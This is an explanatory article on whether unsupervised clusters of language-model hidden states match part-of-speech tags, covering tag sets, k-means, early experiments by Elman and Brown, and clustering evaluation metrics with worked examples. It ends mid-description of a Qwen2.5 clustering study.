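# Do clusters of transformer hidden states match parts of speech?

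## What is clustered, and which categories are looked for

A language model is a program trained to predict text, usually the next word or a word blanked out of a sentence. The training text has no grammatical labels, but the vectors (lists of numbers) that a model computes for determiners often lie near one another, as do those for prepositions and those for punctuation marks. An algorithm given only the vectors can sort them into groups that resemble parts of speech. How closely the groups match depends on which vectors are sorted, how the algorithm works, and which grammar supplies the categories for comparison.

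Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and, at each of its layers, computes one vector, called a hidden state, for each token. A pretrained transformer has been trained to make predictions on a large body of text, before anyone adapts it to a particular task.

A token is one occurrence of a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark that the model reads as a unit. A word type is a word form counted once, however often it occurs. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four word types, and a model with twelve layers computes sixty hidden states for it. The two tokens of "the" usually have different hidden states, because each layer mixes in information from other tokens (only earlier ones, if the model reads strictly from left to right). A clustering study typically runs a large sample of text through a model, keeps the hidden states from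 one layer, and discards everything else, including which word each hidden state came from.

### Parts of speech and tag sets

A part of speech is a grammatical class of words, such as noun or preposition. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, trace a list of eight to a sketch of Greek grammar from about 100 BC, attributed to Dionysius Thrax "or perhaps someone else". A token's part of speech depends on its sentence. "Play", for example, can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, as Levshina (2023) notes, so clusters cannot be checked against a list that gives each word type only one label.

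Linguists divide the parts of speech into closed and open classes. The lecture slides *Sequence Labeling for Part of Speech and Named Entities* (2021) describe closed classes as having relatively fixed membership and consisting mostly of short, frequent words with a grammatical function, such as determiners ("a", "the"), pronouns ("she", "I") and prepositions ("on", "under"). Nouns and verbs are open classes, which gain new members all the time. A few word types account for most determiner tokens, so a "determiner cluster" might hold little besides "the" and "a" and reflect those words rather than their part of speech. Noun tokens are spread over many more word types, and a cluster of thousands of different nouns is much harder to explain as a group of particular words.

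To score clusters, researchers need text that people have already labelled and a tag set, or list of labels. For English they usually use the Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Marcinkiewicz and Santorini, 1993) describes how its tag set was made by cutting down the 87 simple tags of the older Brown Corpus. For instance, it drops the special tags for forms of "be", "do" and "have", because anyone can recover that information from the word itself. The published list has 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. Later users commonly count 45 in all, as *Part of Speech Tagging* (Singh, 2023) does.

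The other common choice is Universal Dependencies, which applies one scheme to many languages. Its *Universal POS tags* lists 17 tags: six for open classes, eight for closed classes, and three for punctuation, symbols and everything else. The Penn tags are finer in some places (six tags for verb forms, not counting modals) and coarser in others, so neither set is simply a summary of the other. Universal Dependencies' *PRON*, *PART* and *POS tags* set out the correspondences for English, and several very frequent words are classified differently in the two schemes.

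| Word | Penn Treebank | Universal Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| "my" | possessive pronoun, separate from "I" and "me" | pronoun, the same tag as "I" and "me" |
| "to" | a tag of its own, for all uses in the original scheme | particle before an infinitive, adposition (the class that includes prepositions) in "to Paris" |
| "this" | determiner everywhere | determiner before a noun, pronoun when it stands alone |
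| "someone" | singular noun | pronoun |
| "not" | adverb | particle |
| "because" | same tag as prepositions | subordinating conjunction |

These differences can change a result without any change in the clusters. In one English corpus, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* counts "to" as a particle 4,019 times, as an adposition 2,217 times, and as something else 73 times. If an algorithm puts every token of "to" in one cluster, that cluster is perfect under the original Penn scheme, but only about 64% of it has the most common tag under Universal Dependencies. An algorithm that separated the "to" in "to go" from the "to" in "to Paris" would get credit for the distinction only under Universal Dependencies.

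The effect is reversed for "my". A cluster holding all the pronouns has no errors under Universal Dependencies. Possessives are 16% of pronoun tokens in the same corpus, so under Penn, which tags them separately, about one token in six in that cluster counts as misplaced for this reason alone. If the algorithm groups "my" with "the", which seems reasonable since both come before a noun, that counts as an error under both schemes.

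The part-of-speech labels are also not entirely certain. Marcus and his co-authors had four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tag the same texts. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words on average when they tagged from scratch, and on 4.1% when they corrected a program's output. The final corpus allows two tags on one word where annotators could not decide, for example between adjective and noun. The Universal Dependencies page on particles describes its English list as "slightly motley" and open to revision. So when a cluster doesn't match the tags, it may group English words incorrectly, or it may reflect a distinction that the people who wrote the guidelines settled by convention.

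### How k-means groups the vectors

The standard algorithm is k-means. The user picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm represents each cluster by a centroid, the mean of its members. It then works as follows:

1. Place k starting centroids, for example on k hidden states chosen at random.
2. Assign every hidden state to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the hidden states now assigned to it.
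4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no assignment changes.

The quantity that k-means tries to make small is the sum of squared distances from the vectors to their centroids:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, $c(i)$ is the cluster that contains it, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is that cluster's centroid. Step 2 cannot raise $J$ because it assigns each vector to whichever centroid gives the smallest term. Step 3 cannot raise it either, because the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them.

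A small example uses four one-dimensional vectors, 0, 2, 10 and 12, with k = 2 and poor starting centroids at 0 and 2. The first assignment puts 0 alone and the other three together, and $J$ is 164. Moving the centroids to the cluster means, 0 and 8, lowers $J$ to 56. Now 2 is closer to the centroid at 0 than to the one at 8, so it joins the first cluster, and $J$ falls to 24. Moving the centroids to the new means, 1 and 11, lowers $J$ to 4, after which neither the assignments nor the centroids change.

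Nothing in this procedure refers to grammar, and the user makes several choices that affect which groups come out.

Each layer produces different vectors for the same tokens, so a study can get a different clustering from each layer.

**Number of clusters.** The lowest achievable $J$ never increases as k grows, and it reaches zero when every distinct vector has its own centroid, so $J$ does not determine k. Setting k to 17 or 45 to match a tag set is natural, but it assumes that the vectors divide about as finely as the tags do.

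**Centring and normalisation.** Centring subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one. This alone doesn't affect k-means, because the distances between points stay the same. It matters when normalisation follows, which usually means scaling each vector to length one. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so distance depends only on direction, and centring changes the directions. Some users instead rescale each coordinate to have the same spread. Without that, a few coordinates with very large variation can account for most of $J$.

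k-means can stop at a poor solution if its starting centroids are badly placed. For example, suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle six units wide and two high, and the two centroids start at the midpoints of the top and bottom edges. The algorithm groups the points into a top pair and a bottom pair and stops immediately with $J$ = 36. Grouping them into left and right pairs would give $J$ = 4. The usual remedy is to run k-means from several random starts and keep the run with the lowest $J$.

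The text sample also affects the clusters, because $J$ has one term per token. A word type with fifty thousand tokens therefore contributes fifty thousand terms. If those tokens lie close together and far from everything else, giving them their own centroid can lower $J$ more than drawing a better boundary among rare nouns. This follows from the objective, so it would hold for any set of vectors with such a frequent word.

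Model tokens do not always match grammatical words. The Penn Treebank splits "won't" into "wo" and "n't" and tags each part, while a transformer's tokenizer may split it elsewhere. The tokenizer may also break a rare noun into three pieces, and a researcher then has to decide whether to use the hidden state of the last piece, average the hidden states of all the pieces, or leave the noun out.

### Why prediction might produce word classes

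Words of the same class occur in similar contexts, so the words that follow one of them resemble the words that follow another. This argument predates transformers. In *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, Brown, deSouza and colleagues gave the example of "Thursday" and "Friday", which appear near much the same words, except in phrases such as "Thank God it's Friday".

A transformer that predicts the next token does so from its final hidden state, $h$. It gives each possible next token $w$ a score $u_w \cdot h$, where $u_w$ is a fixed vector for that token. (Most models rescale $h$ first.) Nearby hidden states therefore produce nearly the same predictions. Since similar text tends to follow "Thursday" and "Friday", training can easily reduce error on both by giving them nearby hidden states.

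This argument makes clusters by word class plausible but does not guarantee them. Two hidden states can give the same predictions and still lie far apart if they differ in directions that barely affect any of the scores. The argument is weaker for earlier layers, whose vectors go through much more computation before they become predictions. Even where it applies, it implies clusters of tokens with similar continuations, which may not match the groups in a tag set. For example, a reader expects an adjective or a noun after both "my" and "the", so the two words would cluster together, although both schemes in the table above separate them. Verbs that need an object would also fall into different clusters from verbs that cannot take one, a distinction that neither tag set makes.

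Small networks provided early evidence that clusters are linked to prediction. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on strings from an artificial grammar and clustered their hidden-layer patterns. The clusters reflected information about the preceding string that was relevant to predicting what came next.

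### Elman's experiment

The best-known early case with words is *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990). Elman trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next word in a sentence. The network reads one word at a time, along with a copy of its previous hidden state, which in this case had 150 numbers. A program generated the training text from 29 nouns and verbs, producing 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", for a total of 27,354 words. Each word was encoded as 31 bits with a different single bit switched on, so the inputs for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "eat".

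After six passes through the text, the network's outputs came close to the true probabilities of the possible next words (average cosine 0.916). Elman then froze the network, ran the text through once more and saved the hidden state for every token. He averaged the states for each word type and grouped the averages with hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by joining the most similar items first. The top split separated verbs from nouns. The verbs then split by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, then into smaller groups such as humans, animals, food and breakable things.

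In a footnote, Elman reported Tony Plate's warning that averaging over all contexts could give "boy" and "man" similar vectors even in a network that had learned nothing. This is because a hidden state in this network depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow much the same words. Elman responded by clustering all the individual tokens. The tree had the same shape, except that each of the 29 branches now divided further into separate occurrences of its word. No token fell into another word's branch. Within the branches for "boy" and "girl", tokens from the start of a sentence mostly grouped apart from tokens at the end.

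The check addresses the averaging, but it does not fully separate the effect of learning from the effect of the preceding words, which also influence the hidden states of single tokens. Clustering the hidden states of an untrained network would have tested this directly, but Elman does not report doing so.

Elman's test with an invented word has a similar limit. He put "zog", with a bit pattern the network had never seen, wherever "man" could occur, and without further training it took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman took this as a sign that the network can place a new word by how it is used. But the network had learned nothing about the new input itself, so the position of "zog" must have been mostly due to its context.

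In Elman's token-level tree, tokens grouped first by word type, and the word types then grouped into nouns and verbs. Cutting the tree into 29 clusters would have given him the 29 words, while cutting it into two would have given him the two parts of speech. The experiment could not show how closed-class words cluster, because his language had no determiners, prepositions or pronouns. Each word also had only one part of speech, so the experiment could not show what happens to a word like "play", which can be a noun or a verb.

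### Brown clustering

In 1992, Brown and his co-authors at IBM derived word classes without a neural network. They wanted a better model for speech recognition and translation, but most possible word sequences never appear even in hundreds of millions of words of text. So their model assigns each word type to one class, predicts the next class from the preceding classes, and then predicts the word from its class.

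With pairs of adjacent words, the average log-probability that such a model gives the text approaches

$$L = -H(w) + I(c_1, c_2)$$

where $H(w)$ is the entropy of the word frequencies and $I(c_1, c_2)$ is the average mutual information between neighbouring classes, a measure of how much one class reveals about the next. Only $I$ depends on how the words are grouped, so the best grouping is the one that maximises it. Finding that grouping exactly is impractical. Brown clustering starts with each word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger loses the least mutual information. For very large vocabularies it starts from the most frequent words and feeds in the rest one at a time.

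Brown and colleagues used this to divide 260,741 word types into 1,000 classes, based on about 366 million words of text. The classes they chose as interesting are tidy: days of the week, months, family members, first names, and one made up of "that" and two misspellings of it. The classes they chose at random are more mixed. One has "ask", "remind", "instruct" and "urge", and another has "force", "ethic" and "stoppage", presumably because all three follow "work".

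They also counted words occurring within about 500 words of each other, leaving out the nearest neighbours, instead of adjacent words. The groups they show from this run follow topic rather than part of speech. For example, "write", "wrote" and "pen" are grouped together, as are "attorney", "trial" and "judge". So grouping words by the contexts they share gives something like grammatical categories only when the context is nearby. A transformer predicts from both near and distant context, so its hidden states plausibly carry both grammatical and topical similarity.

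Simple counts of adjacent words are enough to produce classes that look grammatical, so finding such classes in a transformer is weak evidence of anything particular to transformers. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* reached a related conclusion about recurrent networks, where many different ways of clustering the hidden units gave similar results and the groupings appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences.

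On held-out text, the class model of Brown and colleagues predicted worse than a model that kept every word distinct (a perplexity of 271 against 244, where lower is better). Combining the two did slightly better than either, at 236, so classes helped when added to information about individual words. If the same is true of a transformer, training should favour hidden states that reflect both a token's class and the particular word, and a clustering algorithm may group tokens by either.

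### Three readings

Research on transformers has produced evidence for three interpretations of clusters of hidden states, though most authors address a narrower question about one model or method.

- Plain clustering of a pretrained model's hidden states already finds word classes.
- The classes are present in the hidden states, but other information obscures them until a researcher selects, transforms or trains something to bring them out.
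- The clusters are mainly groups of particular words, and they resemble parts of speech because most of those words usually belong to one.

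## How the match between clusters and tags is scored

Much of the evidence for the three readings consists of scores, and two common scores can give 75% and 60% for the same clusters. A small invented sample shows how. It has 100 tokens: 40 nouns, 30 verbs, 15 determiners and 15 punctuation marks. Suppose an algorithm sorts them into four clusters:

| Cluster | Nouns | Verbs | Determiners | Punctuation | Size |
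|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

In the formulas below, $n_{ct}$ is the number of tokens in cluster $c$ with tag $t$, $n_c$ is the number of tokens in cluster $c$, $n_t$ is the number of tokens with tag $t$, and $n$ is the total number of tokens.

### Naming each cluster after a tag

The most common score is purity. The researcher names each cluster after its most frequent tag, then counts the tokens that carry that tag:

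$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \max_t n_{ct}$$

A and B both become noun clusters, C becomes a verb cluster, and D can take either of its two tags because it has 15 tokens of each. That gives 25 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 75 correct tokens, or 75%. *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?* (Johnson, 2007) calls this measure many-to-one accuracy because many clusters may share one tag.

Naming the clusters requires tagged text, so a purity of 75% is not the accuracy of a tagger that works without labels. Cardenas, Lin and colleagues (2019) raise this as a practical problem in *A Grounded Unsupervised Universal Part-of-Speech Tagger for Low-Resource Languages*, because clustering produces groups but no names for them when a language has no tagged text.

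One-to-one accuracy requires each cluster to take a different tag:

$$\text{one-to-one accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\max_m \sum_c n_{c\,m(c)}$$

Here $m$ assigns tags to clusters, using no tag twice. If there are more clusters than tags, some clusters get no tag and all their tokens count as errors. In the example, A is matched with nouns (25 tokens), C with verbs (20) and D with determiners (15). The only tag left for B is punctuation, and B contains no punctuation, so the score is 60%.

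Johnson matches clusters to tags greedily, first pairing the cluster and tag that share the most tokens, then repeating this with the clusters and tags that remain. This gives the best matching here, but it doesn't always. Suppose cluster X has 10 nouns and 9 verbs, and cluster Y has 9 nouns. The greedy method matches X to nouns and gets 10 tokens right, whereas matching X to verbs and Y to nouns gets 18. Two papers can therefore report different one-to-one accuracies for the same clusters if one matches greedily and the other finds the best matching.

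Both scores depend only on the matched counts, not on which tags the other items in each cluster have. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) illustrates this with three clusters of five items, each containing three items of its main class. In one version, the other two items in each cluster come from different classes, and in the second they come from the same class. Purity is 60% in both versions, although the second clustering is more orderly.

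### Homogeneity, completeness and V-measure

Rosenberg and Hirschberg's alternative needs no matching. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For the tag $T$ of a token drawn at random,

$$H(T) = -\sum_t \frac{n_t}{n}\log_2\frac{n_t}{n}$$

In the example this is 1.87 bits. Once the token's cluster $C$ is known, the uncertainty that remains is

$$H(T \mid C) = -\sum_c\sum_t \frac{n_{ct}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{ct}}{n_c}$$

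A token in A leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about its tag, a token in B 0.81, a token in C none, and a token in D a full bit. The average, weighted by cluster size, is 0.66. Homogeneity is the share of the original uncertainty that the clusters remove, and completeness is the same calculation with clusters and tags exchanged:

$$\text{homogeneity} = 1 - \frac{H(T \mid C)}{H(T)} \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid T)}{H(C)}$$

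Homogeneity is 1 when every cluster contains a single tag, and completeness is 1 when every tag stays in a single cluster. Here homogeneity is 1 − 0.66/1.87 ≈ 0.65. Completeness is 1 − 0.76/1.97 ≈ 0.62, because the nouns occupy two clusters and the verbs three. V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.63:

$$V = \frac{2 \times \text{homogeneity} \times \text{completeness}}{\text{homogeneity} + \text{completeness}}$$

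For Rosenberg and Hirschberg's pair of clusterings, V-measure is 0.14 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

Merging A and B puts all the nouns in one cluster, which has 40 nouns and 10 verbs. Purity stays at 75%, but V-measure rises from 0.63 to 0.72, and one-to-one accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. If a study reports only purity, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm found a noun class or several fragments of one.

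### The adjusted Rand index

Another measure, the Rand index, is the share of token pairs in which the two tokens have either the same cluster and the same tag or different clusters and different tags. The example has 4,950 pairs, of which 825 are the same in both respects and 3,100 are different in both, so the index is 0.79.

That sounds better than it is, since many pairs would agree by accident. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) gives a general correction for chance: subtract the score expected for unrelated groupings, then divide by the highest possible score minus the same expected score. Applied to the Rand index $RI$, this gives the adjusted Rand index:

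$$ARI = \frac{RI - \mathbb{E}[RI]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[RI]}$$

The usual expectation $\mathbb{E}[RI]$ comes from assigning tokens to clusters at random while keeping the size of every cluster fixed. In the example it is 0.60, so the adjusted index is (0.79 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.48. This random model is a convention, and *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives different expectations for drawing from all clusterings with the same number of clusters and for drawing from all clusterings of the tokens.

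Counting pairs gives large classes extra weight, because the number of pairs in a class grows roughly with the square of its size. In the example, nouns account for 40% of the tokens but 55% of the pairs that share a tag, while determiners account for 15% of the tokens and 7% of those pairs. Parts of speech differ a lot in size, and *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) reports that measures based on the Rand index tend to misrepresent similarity when cluster sizes vary widely.

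In the experiments of *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015), the adjusted index stayed close to zero for random groupings. Rosenberg and Hirschberg also object that the index has an unstable baseline, between 0.5 and 0.95, but those figures presumably describe the unadjusted index, because the simulations they cite date from 1983, two years before the paper they cite for the adjusted one.

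### Two scores that need no tags

Balance measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the $k$ clusters. It divides the entropy of the cluster sizes by its maximum, which occurs when all clusters are the same size:

$$\text{balance} = \frac{H(C)}{\log_2 k}$$

The clusters in the example have sizes 30, 20, 20 and 30, so their balance is 1.97/2 ≈ 0.985. The safest value for $k$ is the number of clusters the user asked for. If an algorithm has 45 clusters available but splits the tokens equally between two of them, balance is 0.18 with $k$ = 45 but a perfect 1 with $k$ = 2, which leaves out the empty clusters.

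A higher balance does not always mean a better match. Clusters that matched the four tags in the example exactly would have sizes 40, 30, 15 and 15 and a balance of 0.935, which is lower than the balance of the flawed clustering. Real tag sets are even more uneven. Johnson notes that six tags cover over 55% of the tokens in the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank. Even if those six were equally common, and the other 39 tags equally common among themselves, a perfect clustering into 45 tags would have a balance of at most about 0.87. So a method that pushes balance towards 1 must split frequent classes or merge rare ones. A very low balance can still be a sign that most clusters are nearly empty.

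The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are as groups of vectors. For token $i$, let $a_i$ be the mean distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let $b_i$ be the mean distance to the members of another cluster, for whichever cluster makes this smallest. Then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The silhouette score is the average of $s_i$ over all tokens (by convention, a token alone in its cluster gets zero). It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative $s_i$ means the token is closer on average to another cluster than to its own. The table of counts has no vectors, so we use the one-dimensional k-means example, whose final clusters were {0, 2} and {10, 12}. For the vector 0, $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 11, so $s$ is 9/11 ≈ 0.82. For the vector 2, $s$ is 7/9 ≈ 0.78. By symmetry, 12 and 10 have the same two values, so the average is 0.80.

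The silhouette formula does not use tags, so a high score is evidence that clusters are compact but not that they match parts of speech. Tight clusters of individual words or topics could also score very well. The score also depends on the space in which distances are measured. If the vectors 2 and 10 move to 1 and 11, the silhouette rises from 0.80 to 0.91 although the groups are the same. A method that transforms hidden states before clustering them can therefore raise its score without changing the groups, so scores from different spaces are not comparable.

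### What bad clusterings score

The next table shows the measures for other groupings of the same 100 tokens. The "dealt out" clustering spreads each tag as evenly as possible over four clusters of 25. The row for random pairs gives expected values.

| Grouping | Clusters | Purity | One-to-one | V-measure | Adjusted Rand | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match to the tags | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.935 |
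| A, B, C, D | 4 | 75% | 60% | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.985 |
| A and B merged, C, D | 3 | 75% | 75% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.937 |
| Everything together | 1 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Dealt out evenly | 4 | 40% | 26% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 1 |
| Random pairs | 50 | 64% | at most 8% | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| One cluster per token | 100 | 100% | 4% | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |

Purity reaches 100% when every token has its own cluster, which is useless as a grouping. Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, because both parts can keep the original tag, and purity rises if another tag fits one part better. Even pairing tokens at random gives an expected purity of 64%, compared with 40% for a single cluster. Purity also can't fall below the share of tokens with the most common tag, however bad the clusters are.

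V-measure also rises when the clusters become very small. If $I$ is the mutual information between clusters and tags, homogeneity equals $I/H(T)$ and completeness equals $I/H(C)$, so V-measure is $2I/(H(T)+H(C))$. *FastAMI* (2023) notes that $I$ is expected to rise with the number of clusters, because small clusters match the tags better by chance. The larger $H(C)$ in the denominator only partly offsets this, which is why random pairs still score 0.31. A V-measure of 0.31 is therefore weaker evidence of a match with fifty clusters of two tokens than with four large ones, although the formula works for any number of clusters, as Rosenberg and Hirschberg say.

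Subtracting the mutual information expected by chance helps, but *FastAMI* reports that the adjusted score is still biased towards larger numbers of clusters when every clustering is compared with the same reference, such as a tag set.

### The number of clusters on real text

Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010), in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS Induction*, tested the scores on seven systems that group words without labels. On *Wall Street Journal* text with 45 tags, Brown clustering had a purity of about 68% with 45 clusters and almost 85% with 200. One-to-one accuracy peaked at 25 to 30 clusters, well below the number of tags, and fell as more clusters were added.

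They also tried assigning tags to the clusters on one half of the text and scoring them on the other half. When every token has its own cluster, this reduces the score from 100% to zero, because no cluster from the first half appears in the second. But with up to 200 clusters, the result was almost identical to ordinary purity, so this method does not solve the problem at the numbers of clusters people use.

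V-measure changed much less with the number of clusters. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues recommend it as the best general-purpose score, though they doubt that any one measure suits all purposes. A year earlier, Reichart and Rappoport (2009) had argued against V-measure in *The NVI Clustering Evaluation Measure*. In their example, 100 items are divided equally among ten classes. Putting each item in its own cluster gives a V-measure of 0.667, while ten clusters that are each 70% correct get 0.587. All thirty people they asked preferred the second clustering. Their own measure, NVI, adds the two conditional entropies, $H(T \mid C) + H(C \mid T)$, and divides the sum by $H(T)$. Lower scores are better.

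Sample size explains much of the disagreement. When every token is its own cluster, completeness is $H(T)/\log_2 n$, which shrinks as the sample grows. On the full *Wall Street Journal* text, V-measure for one cluster per token is only 0.35, compared with about 0.63 for Brown clustering with 45 clusters. Reichart and Rappoport's example is therefore a serious warning for a study with a few hundred tokens or hundreds of tiny clusters, but it matters less when a million tokens are grouped into 45 clusters.

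Johnson's experiments show that the choice of score can change which method ranks highest. He used hidden Markov models, an older kind of model that learns a fixed number of unseen categories from untagged text and assigns each token to one of them, so each category serves as a cluster.

| Training method | Categories available | Purity | One-to-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 62% | 40% |
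| Standard | 25 | 56% | 46% |
| Standard | 10 | 43% | 41% |
| Variant that favours uneven sizes | 50 | 50% | 47% |

With 50 categories, the standard method scores 12 points higher than the variant on purity but 7 points lower on one-to-one accuracy. Johnson attributes this to cluster size. The standard method spreads tokens fairly evenly over its categories, so several categories presumably share one common tag. Purity counts all of them as correct, while one-to-one accuracy counts only one.

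In *SVD and Clustering for Unsupervised POS Tagging*, Lamar, Maron and colleagues (2010) call purity the most reliable of the three scores they use. This is easier to defend in their main comparison, where nearly all the systems have the same number of clusters, than in comparisons across different numbers. Cardenas and colleagues found low purity with 17 clusters, moved to 500, and reached 81% on English with Brown clustering. They warn that the change in the number of clusters makes their figures not comparable with earlier ones.

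Purity scores should also be reported with the tag set used, because merging tags can raise them. If the example used one tag for both determiners and punctuation, cluster D would be entirely correct and purity would rise from 75% to 90%. Lamar and colleagues' system had a purity of 73% with 17 clusters on a reduced set of 17 tags, and 66% with 50 clusters on the full set of 45.

For a fixed clustering, merging tags never lowers purity, but it can lower V-measure. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found lower scores when they reduced 17 tags to 13, because the systems had separated kinds of punctuation that share one tag in the smaller set.

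### Why one pure cluster is not a word class

Studies of hidden states often present individual clusters, such as one that is 98% determiners. This percentage is a kind of precision, since it describes only the tokens inside the cluster. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all determiners that the cluster contains. A cluster with 98 determiners and two other tokens is 98% pure whether the text has 100 determiners or 100,000. In the worked example, C is 100% verbs but is missing a third of the verbs in the text, while D has all the determiners but is only 50% pure.

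Per-tag recall shows what overall purity hides. Once the clusters have names, it is the share of each tag's tokens that fall in clusters with that name:

$$\text{recall}(t) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{c\,:\,\text{name}(c)=t} n_{ct}$$

If D counts as a determiner cluster, recall is 100% for nouns (A and B together), 67% for verbs, 100% for determiners and 0% for punctuation. Averaging these, weighted by the number of tokens in each class, gives 75%, the same as purity. A clustering can therefore miss an entire word class and still have a purity of 75%, and the rarer the class, the less missing it lowers purity.

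Recall still needs to be reported with a measure of fragmentation, because it can be high even when a tag is split across many clusters. In the example, noun recall is 100% only because two clusters are both labelled "noun". With 500 clusters, noun recall could be excellent even if no single cluster held more than 2% of the nouns. The number of clusters per tag, or the share of each tag that falls in its largest cluster, would show this fragmentation.

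Some researchers ask a language model whether a cluster has a coherent theme instead of comparing the cluster with tags, but this method can't measure recall if the model is given only the cluster's members.

### Baselines and random starts

Two simple baselines help show how much of a score is due to the clustering algorithm. The first gives every token the most common tag, which scores 40% in the example. The second randomly shuffles the cluster labels among the tokens, keeping the cluster sizes the same, and averages the scores over many shuffles. For clusters of 30, 20, 20 and 30 tokens, this gives a purity of about 42%, slightly above the first baseline because the mix of tags in small clusters varies by chance. Using the general correction for chance, the example's purity of 75% becomes (75 − 42)/(100 − 42), or about 0.57.

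In a large text with few clusters, the two baselines give the same score. Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found a purity of 13.97% on the *Wall Street Journal* text both for a single cluster and for 45 random ones. With thousands of clusters, the random partition scores well above the majority tag, so it is the more informative baseline. Both are easy to beat because they ignore which word is being tagged. Giving each word its own most frequent tag is a much stronger baseline.

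*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) shows what can go wrong without a majority baseline. The paper clusters 2,048 features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It labels each feature by the characters in its associated tokens, mainly as symbolic (punctuation and digits) or alphabetic. The paper's graph-based method had a purity of 0.760, compared with 0.754 for clustering the directions.

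The second clustering had no cluster with an alphabetic majority and scored 0.754. Two variants of the graph method that also lacked such a cluster got the same score. When every cluster is labeled "symbolic", purity equals the share of symbolic features. The paper doesn't report that share, but it is probably 0.754. If so, the graph method scored less than one percentage point higher than labeling everything symbolic would.

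The method's one alphabetic cluster has 161 features and is 51.6% alphabetic, so it holds 83 alphabetic features. On the same assumption, roughly 500 features are not symbolic. If most of those are alphabetic, the cluster's recall is only about one in six.

Finally, scores vary with the seed, the number that fixes an algorithm's random starting positions. Johnson ran his standard method from ten random starts, and one-to-one accuracy ranged from 38% to 45%. In *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-Free Probing of Syntax*, Gupta, Shi and colleagues ran k-means ten times on vectors from multilingual BERT, a transformer trained on text in many languages. Purity against 45 tags averaged 72.4% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so two runs of the same method will often differ by three points or more.

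Comparing two methods therefore requires the mean and spread over several seeds. Choosing the run with the highest purity would use the tags to select the clusters. Choosing the run with the lowest k-means objective $J$ avoids this, because $J$ depends only on the vectors.

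## The view that plain clustering finds word classes

This view holds that word classes are among the largest differences between hidden states. k-means chooses clusters to minimize the squared distances between vectors and their cluster centers, so it will separate nouns from verbs only if that distinction accounts for a good share of the distance between vectors. If it does, k-means can find the classes without labels or a specially trained transformation.

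The claim that plain clustering finds word classes is stronger than the claim that hidden states contain grammatical information. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) studied LLaMA-3-8B, which is a decoder, meaning a transformer that reads strictly from left to right and predicts the next token, as most current language models do. They rewrote its hidden states with a sparse autoencoder and trained probes, which are classifiers that learn from labelled examples, on the result. The probes recovered most of the Universal Dependencies tags well, and closed classes and punctuation most easily. But a probe can use a small difference between vectors and ignore the rest, whereas large differences dominate k-means. Good probe results therefore don't show whether an algorithm without labels would sort tokens the same way.

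### Clusters in Qwen2.5

The most direct recent evidence comes from a September 2026 study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a decoder with about seven billion parameters. Its author took 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text, dropped those shorter than 512 tokens and cut the rest to that length. Excluding the first token of each document left nearly 25 million hidden states at layer 20, which the author centred and scaled to unit length.

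Rumbelow (2026) explains in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that centring matters here because hidden states share a large common component, which makes any two of them point in much the same direction before centring. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Neither centring nor scaling uses grammatical information, so the procedure still counts as plain clustering.

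The author ran k-means with k = 64 on a random sample of a million vectors, then repeatedly split every cluster in two by running k-means on only that cluster's vectors, until there were 2,048 clusters. The author then assigned each of the 25 million vectors to the nearest of the 2,048 final centroids, and that centroid's place in the tree determined which larger clusters the vector belonged to. A first-level cluster in the published results is therefore a union of 32 small regions. It can have a more complicated shape than a cluster from ordinary k-means with k = 64, though this probably makes little difference for most tokens.

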